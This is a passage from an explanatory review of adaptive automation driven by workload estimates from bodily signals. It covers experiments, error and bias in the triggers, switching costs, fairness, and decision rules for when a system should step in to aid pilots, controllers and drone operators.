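| Threats found in the video | 16.1 and 14.4 | 15.9 and 15.4 |

Correct reports rose by 17.1 percentage points with triggered aid and 8.5 with imposed aid, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.01). Response times also improved more with triggered aid (*p* = 0.04). But students in both groups misclassified more changes and found fewer threats once the beeps began. Teo and colleagues suggest that the beeps drew attention away from the video and encouraged hasty answers. Part of the improvement on the map therefore came from attention taken away from the video task.

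The 52.2% for imposed aid is probably correct, although another table in the paper gives an aided dual-task score of 67.8% for the 43 students who had imposed aid in both scenarios. With that score, imposed aid would have produced the larger gain. The 67.8% is probably a copying error, because it is identical to the aided single-task score in the same table. Those 43 students were also among the 47 in the comparison, so if they had averaged 67.8%, the other four would have needed negative scores to bring the average down to 52.2%. The lower figure also matches the 8.5-point gain given in the paper's text.

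In the single task, false reports of a change rose from an average of 0.9 to 1.6 per student with triggered aid, but fell from 0.9 to 0.5 with imposed aid (*p* = 0.03). Correct reports increased by 3 to 4 points in both groups, which was not a reliable improvement. Only ten students triggered the aid in this task, so the rise amounts to seven extra false reports in total, too few to support a firm conclusion about harm.

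### Why the groups are hard to compare

In Teo and colleagues' study, whether students received triggered or imposed aid depended on whether their own signals crossed the threshold, not on random assignment. Those who triggered the aid may have differed from the others in skill, effort or strategy, any of which could affect how much the beeps helped them.

Students in the triggered group also started lower, correctly reporting 38.8% of changes against 43.7%. This gap was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.105), so it could plausibly be due to chance. If it was partly bad luck in a five-minute run, their scores would probably have risen towards the average without any aid. If it was entirely chance, the best estimate of the advantage of triggered aid is the difference between the aided scores alone. That difference is 3.8 points, with a standard error of about 3.4, so the true advantage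 could easily be zero. If the gap reflected a real difference in ability, the advantage could be closer to 8.7 points, the difference between the two groups' gains.

The aid also began at different times. It could come on from minute 3, when students in the later dual-task scenario still had only one task. For a student who triggered it then, two of the five aided minutes would have been single-task work, where aided students reported about 68% of changes correctly. Averaging two minutes at that rate with three at the imposed group's dual-task rate of about 52% gives 58%, a gain of 6 points that would come from the single-task minutes rather than the trigger.

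This probably had a small effect on the group average. Ten students triggered the aid in the single-task scenario. If those activations were spread evenly between minutes 3 and 10, about three would have occurred before minute 5. Three similar cases among the 15 students in the dual-task group would add at most about one point to the group's gain. Tiredness is also an unlikely explanation, because students who never triggered the aid had almost the same unaided dual-task scores in the initial run (44.1%) and later (44.5%).

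A fairer experiment would randomize whether the aid starts immediately or is delayed each time a student's index reaches the threshold, so that the two groups differ only by chance. This would test whether aid works better when the index is high, but not whether individual fitting helps, because every student would have an individual model. Comparing individual and group models requires a second trigger that uses the same signals and weights for everyone.

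### How often the trigger fired

The aid came on before minute 10 for 15 of the 62 students (24%) in the scenario that became a dual task, and for 10 (16%) in the single-task one. The scenarios fixed only the taskload, so these percentages are not strictly hit and false-alarm rates, which would depend on whether each student was overloaded. Teo and colleagues point out that some students may have coped easily with two tasks, while others may have worked unusually hard at one. The 24% would also include any activation in the first five minutes of the dual-task scenario, before the second task began.

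The trigger also had fewer chances to respond to the dual task. The first two-minute window that contained only dual-task data ended at minute 7, and the third ended at minute 8. The system could complete a run of three such windows at only five points from minute 8 to minute 10, compared with 15 points for a run of three windows in the single-task scenario. With equal opportunities, the gap between the two rates might have been wider.

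However, the gap that Teo and colleagues observed could be due to chance. Six students triggered the aid in both scenarios, nine only in the scenario with the second task, and four only in the other. If the trigger were equally likely to fire in either scenario, the 13 students who triggered it in only one would split at least as unevenly as nine to four about 27% of the time.

Six students triggered the aid in both scenarios, more than the two or three we would expect if the two results were unrelated. Some students may have worked close to their limit whatever the task. An unusual initial recording could also have made a student trigger the aid twice, because the system compared both scenarios with the same single-task baseline.

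The way the students' markers were chosen also makes it less certain what the trigger detected. *Your Eyes Controlled the Game* warns against adding a second task to create high load when a model uses eye movements, because the model may learn the gaze pattern the extra task requires. In the robot experiment, the extra task was a video in a separate window, and the possible markers included the number and length of pauses in gaze. For some students, a high index may have partly reflected looking back and forth between the two windows.

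### Later closed loops

Few later experiments have compared individual and group triggers directly. Most use only one kind, so they can show whether a loop works but not whether individual fitting improves it. The Toulouse air traffic system and the German highway system used only individually set thresholds, while the virtual-reality game in *Your Eyes Controlled the Game* used only a group model.

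*AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) compared workload-based guidance from a large language model with an ordinary checklist and with guidance that changed at random, as novice and expert pilots prepared an aircraft for flight. The adaptive version kept pilots in the intended workload range more often, but only according to the classifier for memory load, not those for attention or perception. Pilots did not finish appreciably faster, and they made more errors with guidance than with the checklist. Interviews suggested that some may have become complacent. A trigger can therefore keep measured workload in range more often without improving performance, so a comparison between individual and group triggers has to measure task performance directly.

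*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (February 2026) separates the threshold from the model that produces the estimate. Participants answer questions while a system decides when to offer help from a language model. They first complete a calibration block, rating their load on a seven-point scale, which is used to fit a classifier to each person. Everyone then tries three ways of adjusting the threshold. The aligned version changes it after each question according to the person's performance and response to offers of help, a misaligned version is included for contrast, and a third changes it at random.

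The threshold starts at 12 for everyone, a value chosen from a two-person pilot study, and moves in steps of 1. All three versions use the same personal classifier, so any difference between them comes from how the threshold moves. This is a better controlled test of personal thresholds than the robot experiment because each participant is compared with themselves. It does not test whether fitting the classifier to each person helps, since the classifier stays the same throughout.

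Besides the trigger, a designer might personalise the amount of aid. In *Individual performance markers and working memory predict supervisory control proficiency*, Saqer and Parasuraman (2014) had people do a simulated air defence task manually and with two levels of automation. Measures of individual performance and working memory predicted how effectively they used adaptive automation. A short test before the shift might therefore help to set the amount of aid for each operator, even if the timing followed a common rule.

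Feltman, Vogl and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring aviator workload using EEG*, adjusted the workload of a simulated flight separately for each of eight Army aviators. They recorded the aviators' EEG but did not use it to control any aid. Adjusting workload in this way could make a comparison of triggers more sensitive by bringing every operator close to their own limit, as in the three-operator example. But each operator would have to face the same difficulty under both triggers, or the effect of difficulty would again be mixed up with the effect of the trigger.

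### What a direct test would need

In a direct test, each operator would work with both an individual and a group trigger, in random order, at the same difficulty and with the same form of aid. The researchers would need to train the group model only on other people's data. They would also need to match the total time the aid was on, because a trigger that fires more often may help simply by giving more aid. A condition with randomly timed aid could show how much the aid helps regardless of when it comes on.

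Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the drone study. In the robot experiment, individual gains from aid had a standard deviation of 10 to 12 percentage points. Suppose the difference between an operator's scores under the two triggers varies about as much, with a standard deviation of *s* = 11, and the individual trigger has a true average advantage of *d* = 4 points. For an 80% chance of detecting this advantage at the usual 0.05 cut-off, the number of operators is approximately

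$$n \approx 7.85\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2 = 7.85\left(\frac{11}{4}\right)^2 \approx 59$$

A study with six operators would reliably detect only an advantage of about 13 points or more. Larger samples take a lot of time when the task is realistic. Russell needed about 24 hours of training and four hours of data collection for each drone operator. At that rate, a study of 60 people would take almost 1,700 hours.

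As with accuracy, operators could differ widely around the average. A 4-point advantage could mean that everyone gains 4 points, or that one operator in five gains 20 and the rest gain nothing. In the second case, most calibration sessions would be wasted if everyone had one, and it would be better to identify the operators whom the group model fits badly and calibrate only for them.

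## What happens when workload is misestimated?

A wrong workload estimate can cause a false activation (unneeded aid) or a missed activation (no aid during overload). A late response causes both errors, because aid is missing when a busy spell starts and stays on after it ends. Any operator can experience these errors occasionally, whereas a lasting bias is an error in the same direction every time for the same operator. The shared pupil threshold was biased in this way, since it constantly aided one operator and never aided another.

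### Random error and lasting bias

A lasting bias does more harm than random error of the same average size. Suppose one estimator makes random errors in each two-second window that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, so it is wrong by 0.24 on average. Another reads 0.24 too low in every window for one operator. The threshold is 0.5, and the operator's true score during overload is 0.7.

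| | Random error | Lasting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in one window | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Average error after averaging over 30 seconds | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Chance that the average is below the threshold during overload | 0.5% | 100% |

Averaging workload estimates over time largely cancels out random errors but does not reduce a constant error. If the system consistently underestimates an operator's workload, waiting for several high readings in a row does not help either, because none of that operator's readings will be high.

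Random error and bias also affect a team differently. If random error gives each of ten controllers unneeded aid for 10% of an eight-hour shift, each puts up with 48 minutes of it. If a biased model gives one controller unneeded aid for the whole shift and the others none, the team average is still 10%, but the same person bears all of it on every shift and the other nine have no reason to complain.

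### Why most activations can be unwarranted

Even an estimator that is usually right for every operator can trigger mostly unneeded aid, because overload is rare. Suppose a system judges 1,000 separate time windows, the operator is overloaded in 50 of them (5%), and the estimator is right 80% of the time whether or not the operator is overloaded. It detects 40 of the overloaded windows, misses 10, and raises false alarms in 190 of the other 950. If each alarm activates the aid, only 40 of 230 activations, or 17%, are warranted.

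If *p* is the proportion of windows with overload, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, then

$$\text{proportion warranted} = \frac{p \times \text{TPR}}{p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p)\times \text{FPR}}$$

The result depends heavily on accuracy:

| How often the estimator is right in each class | Correct activations | False activations | Proportion warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 380 | 7% |
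| 80% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 90% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 99% | about 50 | about 10 | 84% |

A group model that is right 80% of the time on average may be right only 60% of the time for an operator it fits badly. That operator would get twice as many false activations as the average operator, and only one activation in 14 would be warranted.

At 80% accuracy there are 19 false activations for every missed one, so a missed activation has to do 19 times as much harm as a false one for the total harm from each to be equal, which may be the case in some jobs. Vogl notes that the relative harm depends on how drastic the intervention is, whether the operator can reverse it, and how much time there is to recover. Hiding a few irrelevant aircraft for half a minute is a much smaller mistake than taking over the steering.

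### What a switch costs the operator

False activations would matter less if operators could adjust instantly to a change of automation. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, measured what happens around such a change. Forty people, nearly all of them military officers, worked on the MATB for 20 minutes. After 5, 10 and 15 minutes, the tracking task switched between manual and automatic control. Because these times were fixed in advance, the experiment measured the effects of switching, not the quality of a workload estimate.

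Participants' pupils were wider after a switch than before it when Rowan compared periods of 5, 15 or 30 seconds, but the difference was not statistically significant over 60 seconds. Rowan concludes that a switch adds to workload for up to 30 seconds, even when the new mode is easier. But surprise also widens the pupils, and task scores did not change reliably around the switches. The software recorded those scores only as five-second averages, which could have hidden brief lapses.

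Many participants also lost track of which tasks the machine was doing, a problem known as mode confusion. Fifteen of the 40 did not immediately notice that tracking was automatic, despite extra training and six visible or audible cues. In an earlier experiment in the same dissertation, six people misread the mode and got none of the intended relief. Missing a switch back to manual would probably be more dangerous, because nobody would be doing the task.

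A rough calculation shows how much time unneeded switches could take. If the 1,000 windows in the base-rate example last 30 seconds each, they cover just over eight hours. If the errors are unrelated, the 190 false alarms would form about 150 separate activations, each of which switches the aid on and then off. At up to 30 seconds of extra effort per switch, the operator could spend up to two and a half hours of the shift adjusting to aid that was never needed. Smoothing and separate thresholds would reduce the number of switches, but only if the errors were random.

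Rowan also included the workload of switching in a computer model of the task, built with IMPRINT, a program that predicts workload by adding up the demands of everything the operator is doing. At first the model assigned no workload to switches. Rowan then added a 30-second "state transition" task with a demand of 7.6, compared with 11.3 for manual tracking and 1.7 for watching automatic tracking. Handing over the tracking therefore lowers predicted workload by 9.6 points in the long run, but by only 2 points during the first 30 seconds, when the transition demand is added. Including the transition task raised average predicted workload over the whole 20 minutes by 1 to 2 points, from about 29. The figure of 7.6 came from the program's standard values, not from the pupil data, so the model illustrates the added workload of switching but does not confirm its size.

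### Awareness, reliance and skill

The Army aviators who worked with a task-based trigger understood the situation less well when the system imposed its changes than when they made the changes themselves. Vogl and colleagues also tracked the aviators' eyes. When the system imposed the changes, the aviators looked at the fuel task for 18% or 33% of the time it was automated, depending on the display. When they made the changes themselves, they looked at it for 12% or 14% of that time. Imposed automation therefore left them with less free attention than it should have, because they spent some of it checking the automated task.

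Scores for answering radio messages averaged 48 and 41 out of 100 when the system imposed changes, and 62 and 77 when the aviators chose them. Automation may account for some of this gap, because aviators who chose the changes could leave the radio automated. However, the aviators did slightly better on one kind of awareness, reporting the current state of the display, when the system imposed changes.

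None of these were false activations, since the task model called for each change. Operators would probably find an imposed change at least as disruptive when nothing in the task explained it, though this is an inference.

Once the aid is on, the operator may drift out of the loop, losing the up-to-date picture of the task needed to take it back. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* explains that people who resume a task when automation fails can be slower or less accurate than if they had done it manually throughout. The paper describes a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that as automation took on more of the work, workload fell and routine performance improved, but awareness and performance after a failure got worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The relief may be worth that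 risk for an overloaded operator, but a false activation exposes an operator to the risk when they don't need the relief.

False activations could increase or decrease operators' reliance on automation. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, studied 17 military aviators who could automate any part of the MATB, either on their own initiative or when the system prompted them. Task scores were about 1 point higher for every extra 10% of the time that automation was on, but workload ratings were no lower (*p* = 0.957). Aviators were more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was high. The busiest operators may therefore be the least likely to question a wrong prompt, although the experiment did not test this.

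Operators may also stop trusting a system that keeps making mistakes. McCrea, Geršak and Novak (2017), in *Absolute and Relative User Perception of Classification Accuracy*, told 80 people that a video game would adjust its difficulty to their brain activity, but set the accuracy of the adjustments in advance. Each person played twice, at different accuracies. Most could distinguish accuracies 16.7 percentage points apart, and satisfaction with the adjustments rose with accuracy (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers tentatively suggest that 70 to 80% is acceptable for a game. These results concern enjoyment, so they do not show how inaccurate an aid must be before a pilot or controller starts to ignore it or switches it off.

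The effect of misestimation on skill is the least certain. Vogl and colleagues warn that relying too much on automation can weaken pilots' skills through lack of practice. Closed-loop experiments usually last minutes or hours, too short to observe this. The risk should be greatest when a lasting bias keeps the aid on all the time, because the operator then gets no manual practice and would be poorly prepared if the aid failed.

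### Missed and late aid

According to *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, overload worsens performance and makes errors more likely, which is the basic reason to fear missed activations. In the most direct measurement, Russell's drone operators found fewer targets in hard images when aid was absent or badly timed.

Aid can also disappear just when the work gets harder, as happens when an operator's signal responds to load in the opposite direction from usual. *Adaptive automation*, a 2018 driving experiment, tested a similar situation. In one condition, automatic steering took over whenever something drew the driver's eyes from the road. In another, drivers supervised the automatic steering and had to take back control during those same distractions. Drivers reported the lowest workload in the first condition, while the second took them directly from low demands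 to high ones. But the automatic steering never failed and needed no supervision when it took over, so real systems would probably provide less relief.

Lasting bias also changes the pattern of missed activations. Suppose the 50 overloaded windows in the base-rate example form five episodes of ten windows each. If the estimator misses 20% of windows at random, the operator will nearly always get some aid within the first two or three windows of an episode, and the chance of missing a whole episode is about one in ten million. If the estimate is always too low for a particular operator, that operator gets no aid in any of the five episodes. They may be worse off than with no system if they expect aid and so wait longer to ask a colleague for help. No experiment described so far has measured this effect.

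Late aid can miss most of a short busy spell. Suppose an operator's workload jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 for 20 seconds and then falls back, while the system compares a 30-second average with a threshold of 0.5. If the aid has no effect on workload, the average crosses the threshold after 15 seconds and stays above it until second 35. The aid is on for 20 seconds, but only the first 5 fall within the busy spell. Boehm and colleagues found that spare capacity can change within seconds, so such spells may be common. If operators need up to 30 seconds to adjust to a switch, this kind of aid could add more effort than it saves.

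### When the aid changes the evidence

A closed loop can also create errors that were absent when engineers tested the estimator. Most models learn from recordings of people working without aid. Once the aid comes on, it may change the signals directly, even if the operator's workload stays the same. In simplified form, a signal is

$$x = r + bL + cA$$

where *r* is the resting level, *L* is the workload, *b* is the signal's response to workload, and *A* is 1 when the aid is on and 0 when it is off. The term *c* is the aid's direct effect on the signal. A model trained without aid has no information about *c*, so it estimates

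$$\hat{L} = \frac{x-r}{b} = L + \frac{cA}{b}$$

Suppose an operator's heart rate is 60 beats a minute at rest and rises by 10 for each unit of workload. An aid takes over a joystick task whenever the workload estimated from heart rate exceeds 0.5, and moving less lowers the heart rate by 3 beats a minute. At a workload of 0.7, the aid comes on. The estimate then drops to 0.4, so the aid goes off, the estimate returns to 0.7, and the cycle repeats. If other tasks keep the operator just as busy while the aid is on, workload has not fallen and the whole drop in the estimate is an error.

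The opposite effect can keep aid on indefinitely. If the aid darkens the screen, the operator's pupils widen, which might raise a pupil-based estimate by 0.2. An operator with a true workload of 0.4 would then score 0.6 for as long as the aid was on. One random false activation would be enough to start this. Because *c* and *b* vary between people, the same aid could switch on and off repeatedly for one operator and stay on indefinitely for another.

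Researchers at the University of Colorado suspect that a problem of this kind affected an adaptive system that Jacob Kintz described in a 2024 dissertation. The system helped people handle faults in a simulated life-support system for a space habitat. It used estimates of their workload, trust and situation awareness to adjust how much it explained and how much it decided by itself. *Real-time Cognitive State Estimates Modeling Using Embedded Measures for Adaptive Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Huertas, 2025) reports that these estimates had limited accuracy, "potentially" because the models were trained on data from people using a version that did not adapt.

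Huertas investigated the effects of misestimating workload with data from two groups. The system's mode had stayed the same throughout each trial for 14 people and had changed at random with each warning for another ten. The models estimated workload ratings on a ten-point scale for people outside the training data.

| Data for training and testing | People | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
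| Fixed mode in each trial | 14 | 1.25 |
| Fixed mode in each trial, fewer people | 10 | 2.98 |
| Changing modes | 10 | 1.68 |
| Both groups combined | 24 | 1.74 |
| Always guessing the middle of the scale | none | 2.85 |

The number of people had a larger effect on the error than the changing modes did. When Huertas cut the fixed-mode group to ten people, the error more than doubled and exceeded the error from guessing the middle of the scale every time. The difference between the first and third rows may therefore not mean that changing modes make workload harder to estimate. Huertas also trained and tested each model on the same kind of data. Testing the suspected problem properly would require training a model on people with fixed modes and applying it to people with changing ones.

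Huertas added information about how often the mode had changed, but this reduced the error only from 1.68 to 1.64 at best. More than half of the trials contained just one warning, so the mode often had no chance to change. On the model's internal scale, changing the mode could shift workload by at most 0.30, which is less than the smallest step between adjacent workload ratings (0.34), so the system could have done little to relieve an overloaded operator even with a perfect estimate.

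The loop's mistakes can also be hard to detect from its own records. After a false activation, the estimate will often fall by chance, and the operator will usually perform well because there was no overload. A log of the 230 activations in the base-rate example could therefore look like 230 successes, although 190 were unnecessary. The ten missed windows would go unrecorded unless the operator made a visible error. Vogl warns against treating improvement after an intervention as proof that the operator has recovered, or letting repeated interventions reinforce a wrong interpretation. Retraining the model on such a log could make its bias worse.

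### Unequal errors between groups

Lasting bias may be more common in some groups than in others, because age, medication and thick hair can affect the readings. A group model trained mostly on young, healthy people is likely to fit older operators and those on medication less well. Suppose the false positive rate is 10% for 90 operators and 40% for ten others who share such a characteristic. Someone who saw only the overall rate of 13% would not know that the rate was four times higher in one group than in the other.

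Measuring the difference in error between groups requires enough people from each group, and many samples are too unbalanced for that. The 24 aviators in the experiment by Vogl and colleagues included one woman. Rowan's 40 participants included 11 women, but their average age was 34 and most were mid-career officers. The causes of unequal error are well understood, but its size in a working system is largely inferred.

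Equal error rates would not make the system equally useful to everyone. Suppose the estimator correctly classifies 80% of overloaded time windows and 80% of all other windows for both newcomers and veterans, but newcomers are overloaded in 20% of windows and veterans in 1%. In 1,000 windows, the aid activates correctly 160 times and falsely 160 times for a newcomer, so half of its activations are warranted. For a veteran, it activates correctly 8 times and falsely 198 times, so only about 4% are warranted. Veterans who complain that the aid keeps interrupting them for no reason may be right, even if the estimator is as accurate for them as for anyone else.

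### Wrong estimates in staff records

An employer who stored workload estimates could use them to judge who copes well with the job. With an estimator that is right 80% of the time, an operator who is never overloaded would still appear overloaded in 20% of windows. An operator who is overloaded 5% of the time would appear so in 23%. A third operator, who is never overloaded but for whom the estimator is wrong 40% of the time, would appear overloaded in 40%. A manager who ranked the three by their records would wrongly conclude that the third copes worst, and more months of data would make the ranking look more reliable without correcting it.

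Asking the operators might not correct the mistake. In the helicopter simulator study by Masters, most participants moved some of their own ratings closer to the system's estimates after seeing them. Those participants had nothing at stake, but an employee whose job depended on the record might be even less willing to contradict it, or might try to influence the signals, for instance by breathing slowly.

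### Has misestimated workload caused an accident?

Investigators do not appear to have attributed any documented accident to a wrong workload estimate. This is weak evidence of safety, because there is little sign that any system in regular service uses such estimates to control automation.

The closest cases involve systems that monitor attention. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) investigated two fatal crashes, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. In both, drivers using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, failed to respond to stationary vehicles ahead. According to Collision Repair Mag's report on the findings, the San Antonio driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen. In Philadelphia, the NTSB blamed alcohol and distraction, probably by a phone, and the car was travelling about 27 miles an hour over the speed limit. The NTSB linked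 the distraction in both crashes to overreliance on the automation.

The findings also criticised Ford's driver-monitoring system, which "did not effectively mitigate visual distraction and driver disengagement". This resembles a missed activation, since the system failed to get an inattentive driver to respond in time, although it monitored attention rather than workload. The NTSB noted that US rules do not require cars with partial automation to record the data that investigators need. Without a record of the signals, the estimate and the state of the automation, investigators could hardly tell whether a wrong workload estimate had contributed to a crash.

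## How should a system act on an estimate it cannot fully trust?

Some workload estimates will always be wrong, so a designer has to decide how strong the evidence of overload must be before the system acts. That depends on how much the aid helps an operator who needs it and how much it harms one who doesn't.

### The break-even probability

Suppose aid brings a benefit *B* to an overloaded operator and has a cost *C* for one who is not overloaded, both compared with doing nothing. If the probability of overload is *p*, the average result of giving the aid is

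$$pB - (1-p)C$$

The aid is worth giving when this is above zero, which means when

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

Hiding irrelevant aircraft from a controller's screen does little harm if one click brings them back. If the benefit of acting during overload is *B* = 10 and the harm of acting without overload is *C* = 1, in invented units, the system should act once the probability of overload exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. Taking control away from a pilot may help more but can also do far more damage. With *B* = 20 and *C* = 60, the threshold is 75%.

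In the earlier base-rate example, only 40 of 230 activations were warranted. Hiding aircraft each time would still produce a net gain of 40 × 10 − 190 × 1 = 210 units, but taking control each time would produce a net loss of 190 × 60 − 40 × 20 = 10,600 units. An engineer therefore needs to know what an estimator will control to judge whether it is good enough.

In practice, *B* and *C* are rough judgements. *C* includes the effort of each switch, which is one reason to use separate thresholds for turning the aid on and off. *B* depends on whether the aid suits the task. For example, slowing the drones in Russell's experiment did not improve performance on the fault task. For such an aid, *B* is zero, so the threshold is 100% and no estimate can justify using it.

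The rule also needs probabilities calibrated for the individual operator. Suppose a group model gives ten operators a 20% probability of overload whenever it detects a certain pattern of signals. When the pattern appears, five of them are overloaded 38% of the time and the other five only 2%. The model is calibrated for the group but wrong for every member of it. With the 9% threshold, all ten get the aid, although the second five would be better off without it. With a 25% threshold, nobody gets aid, although the first five should.

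Correcting this requires knowing when each operator was really overloaded. An operator who is overloaded 5% of the time is overloaded for only 24 minutes of an eight-hour shift, and someone has to label those minutes.

### Acting only at high confidence

In *Dynamic Difficulty Using Brain Metrics of Workload* (2014), Afergan, Peck and colleagues built two precautions into a system that adjusted how many simulated drones a person had to manage. Twelve people each guided three to seven drones to targets while avoiding moving no-fly zones. A model trained on each person's fNIRS recordings from 1-back and 3-back tasks estimated whether their workload was low or high. The system added or removed a drone only when the model's confidence averaged above 80% over eight seconds, and then made no further change for 20 seconds.

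The other precaution was to remove only drones with no obstacle in their path, since the participant had no reason to be watching them. People in a pilot study found this less disruptive than losing a drone that needed a new route.

For comparison, each participant also did a ten-minute run in which the system added and removed drones at random times. An average of 3.25 drones strayed into a no-fly zone when brain activity controlled the changes, 35% fewer than the average of 5 when the changes were random. Participants guided about the same number of drones safely to their targets in both runs. They had slightly fewer drones to manage in the brain-controlled run (an average of 4.41, compared with 4.69), a difference that was not statistically significant but may have contributed to the reduction in no-fly zone entries.

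The experiment supports using brain activity to time the changes, but it did not test either precaution, because it had no condition in which the system acted at lower confidence or removed drones that needed attention. Random timing is also a weak comparison, as it was in Prinzel's experiment.

By the break-even rule, an 80% threshold is right if an unneeded change does four times as much harm as a needed one does good. That seems too cautious for removing a drone that nobody is watching. The 80% is also the model's confidence that brain activity looks more like the 3-back task than the 1-back task, not the probability of overload. Afergan and colleagues chose the figure based on pilot studies.

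If the system changes only what the operator does not need to monitor, it also relieves the operator less. A drone with a clear path needs little attention, so removing it frees little capacity at that moment. Removing a drone that is heading for an obstacle would free more, but would also confuse the operator more.

A confidence threshold does not protect all operators equally. If a model's confidence never exceeds 70% for someone with weak signals, a higher threshold means that person never gets aid. For another operator, the model may be confident but biased, and the threshold will not filter out those errors.

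### Showing the estimate to the crew

Another safeguard is to let people decide what to do about the estimate. In *Evaluation of the Display of Cognitive State Feedback*, Dorneich, Passinger and colleagues (2017) tested a cockpit display that rated both pilots' workload as low, medium or high and showed the last five minutes as a timeline. It also showed a written alert when one pilot's workload was high and the other's was low, but it never reassigned tasks itself. One argument for such a display is that some pilots are reluctant to admit they are overloaded, and their colleagues may be too busy to notice.

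Six men, one with a private pilot's licence, worked on a two-person version of the MATB in an A320 simulator. Each man's partner was a member of the research team posing as another participant. The two could transfer only the radio task between them. During each 15-minute trial, the researchers created several imbalances in taskload, and the partner stepped in if the participant had not acted within a minute.

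| Average per trial | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Time with unbalanced workload, first division of tasks | 190 seconds | 125 seconds |
| Time with unbalanced workload, second division of tasks | 212 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Correct offers or requests to share | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Incorrect offers or requests to share | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The rise in incorrect requests was not statistically significant, and performance on the tasks did not reliably change. The trials with the display always came second, so practice may explain part of the improvement, although participants had trained at length beforehand.

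A larger limitation is that the display showed the taskload the researchers had set, not an estimate from bodily signals. The experiment therefore shows what pilots might do with a nearly perfect display. Participants said they trusted it and rarely disagreed with it. When they did disagree, they said, it showed high workload and they felt theirs was medium. Dorneich and colleagues leave open how accurate a real estimate would have to be to keep that trust. Pilots who trust the display might also accept its mistakes, as participants in the helicopter simulator did when they moved their ratings towards the system's estimates.

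A display of the workload estimate suits a crew better than a lone operator, because when one pilot is overloaded, the other may have time to read it and offer help. A drone supervisor working alone would have to read it at the busiest moment.

### Letting the operator override the system

An override makes a false activation less harmful because the operator can cancel it. If this reduces *C* from 60 to 20 in the transfer-of-control example, the break-even probability falls from 75% to 50%. But the operator has to notice the change first, which many people in Rowan's experiment did not do straight away. Cancelling also takes attention, and an override does not help with missed activations unless the operator can also use it to switch the aid on.

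An override does not guarantee that people will accept a system. In *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, a survey for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Berlenga (2025) asked 231 aviation professionals about imagined uses of AI. One system could break off a landing by itself, although the pilot could override it. Its average acceptance was 4.27 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly below the 4.47 for a system that measured pilots' workload from bodily signals. These are opinions about short descriptions, so they are weak evidence of how people would behave with a working system.

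### Predicting performance without naming a mental state

A system meant to prevent mistakes could try to predict the operator's performance instead of estimating whether they are overloaded, tired or stressed. This prediction is easier to check, because the system can later compare it with what the operator did. It also avoids labels that may mean different things for different people.

*Predicting task performance for intelligent human-machine interactions* (Heard, Baskaran and Adams, 2022) compared this approach with one that estimates workload first. Thirty people worked on the MATB on two days, and neural networks predicted their overall performance, on a scale from 0 to 1, up to five minutes ahead. One version used features of heartbeat, breathing, movement and similar signals, and the other used workload estimates that an earlier model had made from those features.

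| How far ahead | Correlation with performance, from bodily signals | Correlation with performance, from workload estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 30 seconds | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 2 minutes | 0.01 | 0.17 |

These results come from group models tested on people whose data was not used in training. Predictions were worse without the workload estimate, but this does not prove that prediction requires estimating a mental state. The workload estimator had learned from the output of IMPRINT, the program Rowan also used, so the version with the estimate may have benefited from extra information about the task's demands. Neither version used the task's own records, though a practical system probably would.

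Even the better group model's estimates of current performance were off by about 0.11 on average. Average performance was 0.91 under low load, 0.82 under normal load and 0.72 under overload, so the error was about as large as the drop from one load level to the next.

Heard and colleagues also made an individual version of the group model for each person by training it further on that person's data from day one and the first half of day two. This reduced the average error by about 0.02 and raised the correlations by 0.36 on average. However, they tested the individual versions only on the second half of day two, and the group model on all of day two.

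The individual versions also predicted five minutes ahead almost as well as they estimated the present. Signals from the body could hardly reveal a change in taskload that had not yet happened, but the taskload changed every five minutes in one of three fixed orders, which may have helped the models.

### Vogl's six layers

In November 2026, Vogl proposed combining several of these safeguards in a chain of six layers. Each layer limits the inferences allowed in the next and passes on the evidence together with any doubts about it, instead of merging those doubts into a single confidence score.

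| Layer | What the system has to establish |
|---|---|
| Sensing | The measurements cover what the system is meant to predict |
| Signal quality | They are reliable enough, with any defects on record |
| Baseline and context | The operator's reference values apply to the present task |
| State inference | The evidence favours one mental state over the alternatives |
| Forecasting | A specific problem is likely within a useful time |
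| Adaptation policy | A permitted action is better than doing nothing |

If the system cannot distinguish effort from fatigue, it can skip the fourth layer and forecast performance directly from the third, provided that researchers have validated this method separately.

Vogl illustrates the chain with a hypothetical pilot flying an instrument approach by hand. The monitoring system forecasts the risk that the aircraft will stray sideways in the 30 seconds around when its guidance system locks on to the radio beam marking the runway's centreline. About a minute beforehand, head movements spoil the EEG, so the monitoring system discards the affected data and continues with a smaller, previously tested set of signals. The pilot's physiological activation is moderate, which is normal for an approach. The system cannot distinguish engagement from straining to keep up, so it assigns no mental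 state. The forecast risk is low, and the system does not intervene.

Then the pilot's gaze narrows to part of the display, radio replies slow, and the aircraft begins to drift off its path. The system still does not label the pilot's mental state, but the forecast risk now exceeds the limit, so it postpones a routine reminder on the pilot's tablet until after the critical half-minute. It does not take control, because a high probability of trouble (*p* in the break-even rule) is not evidence that taking control would help, and the benefit of doing so (*B*) is unknown.

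If the forecast became unavailable, the system would switch to a fallback chosen in advance rather than assume the situation was safe. For example, it could tell the pilot that monitoring had degraded. This addresses a weakness of a simple confidence threshold, which responds the same way whether the pilot is probably fine or the system cannot tell.

The example assumes that somebody has already done the hardest parts, which are validating the forecast, the smaller set of signals and the effect of postponing the reminder. The warning signs in the second half are also mostly behavioural, so a system without body sensors might have reached the same decision. Frequent checks can also leave the system without a forecast. If the evidence passed each of the four checks on the direct route 90% of the time, and failures were unrelated, a forecast would be available only about 66% of the time.

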